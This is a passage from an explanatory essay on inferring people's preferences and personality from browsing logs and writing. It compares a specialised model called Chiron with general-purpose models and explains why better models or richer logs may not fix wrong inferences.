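She would still be judging plans rather than evenings she had actually spent, so the assistant should follow a randomly chosen plan on some other evenings and ask her the next morning, and again a week later, whether she is glad she spent the time that way. Most of these steps are cheap compared with inferring the preference. Chen and colleagues spent about $79 on computing to build one profile from shopping sessions, although they did not try to keep the cost down.

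### Whether better models or richer logs would help

Models have improved since these experiments, and researchers have begun to train them specifically to assess people. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experiments. It scores people on 109 psychological characteristics, including their values.

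When Chiron scored people from their own writing, its scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire results. General-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. Training for the task helped, but at a correlation of 0.39 the two measures share only about 15% of their variation. Even if the questionnaires had a reliability of just 0.6, correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.50.

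Youyou and colleagues had reached 0.56 more than a decade earlier with Likes and a much simpler method. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people, characteristics and questionnaires, but it gives no reason to think that a more powerful model can make up for unsuitable data. Chiron also had an advantage over anyone with a click log, since people often write about how they feel and what they care about.

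Ye and colleagues found that the general-purpose models described people as too similar. On five personality traits, the spread of the models' scores was about 40% of the spread in people's own answers, compared with 57% for Chiron. A model that rates everyone close to the average is rarely badly wrong, but it misses the preferences that make a person unusual.

Chiron also correctly predicted 50% of the answers researchers had hidden from it, compared with 38–42% for the other models. On four questionnaires left out of its training for this task, it got 39% right, compared with 31–37% for the others. Most of these tests used some of a person's questionnaire answers to predict others. As with predicting clicks from clicks, success shows that the answers are related, but it doesn't show that either set describes what the person would choose.

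More of the same data may add little. Kalimeri and colleagues found that prediction scores for their most active computer users hardly improved after about 40 websites per person. Richer data can help more, since a log that includes the page lets researchers distinguish famine reports from football results. The shopping sessions had this kind of detail, with about 275 actions per person, but still revealed little about personality. However, they covered only one shop. A record of everything a person does on a screen might reveal more, though it would still miss their life away from the screen.

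Whether an improvement would help depends on why an inference is wrong.

| Why the inference is wrong | Would a better model help? | Would a richer log help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood what was on the page | Yes | Sometimes |
| The log contains only the names of websites | A little | Yes |
| Ana's choir leaves no trace on a screen | Only by guessing from similar people | Only if it covers life away from the screen |
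| Liking gossip and following the layout lead to the same clicks | No | Only if the layout sometimes changes |
| Ana wants different things at midnight and in the morning | It may notice the conflict | It may show how often it happens, but not which wish should count |

A better model may also make wrong inferences harder to spot. A model that has learned more about people in general can write a more convincing description of Ana from very little evidence. An analyst who reads that she is "a caring person who puts off rest to help others" may find this believable of a nursing student. To check whether the description came from her log, the analyst can give the model another student's log and see whether it writes the same thing.
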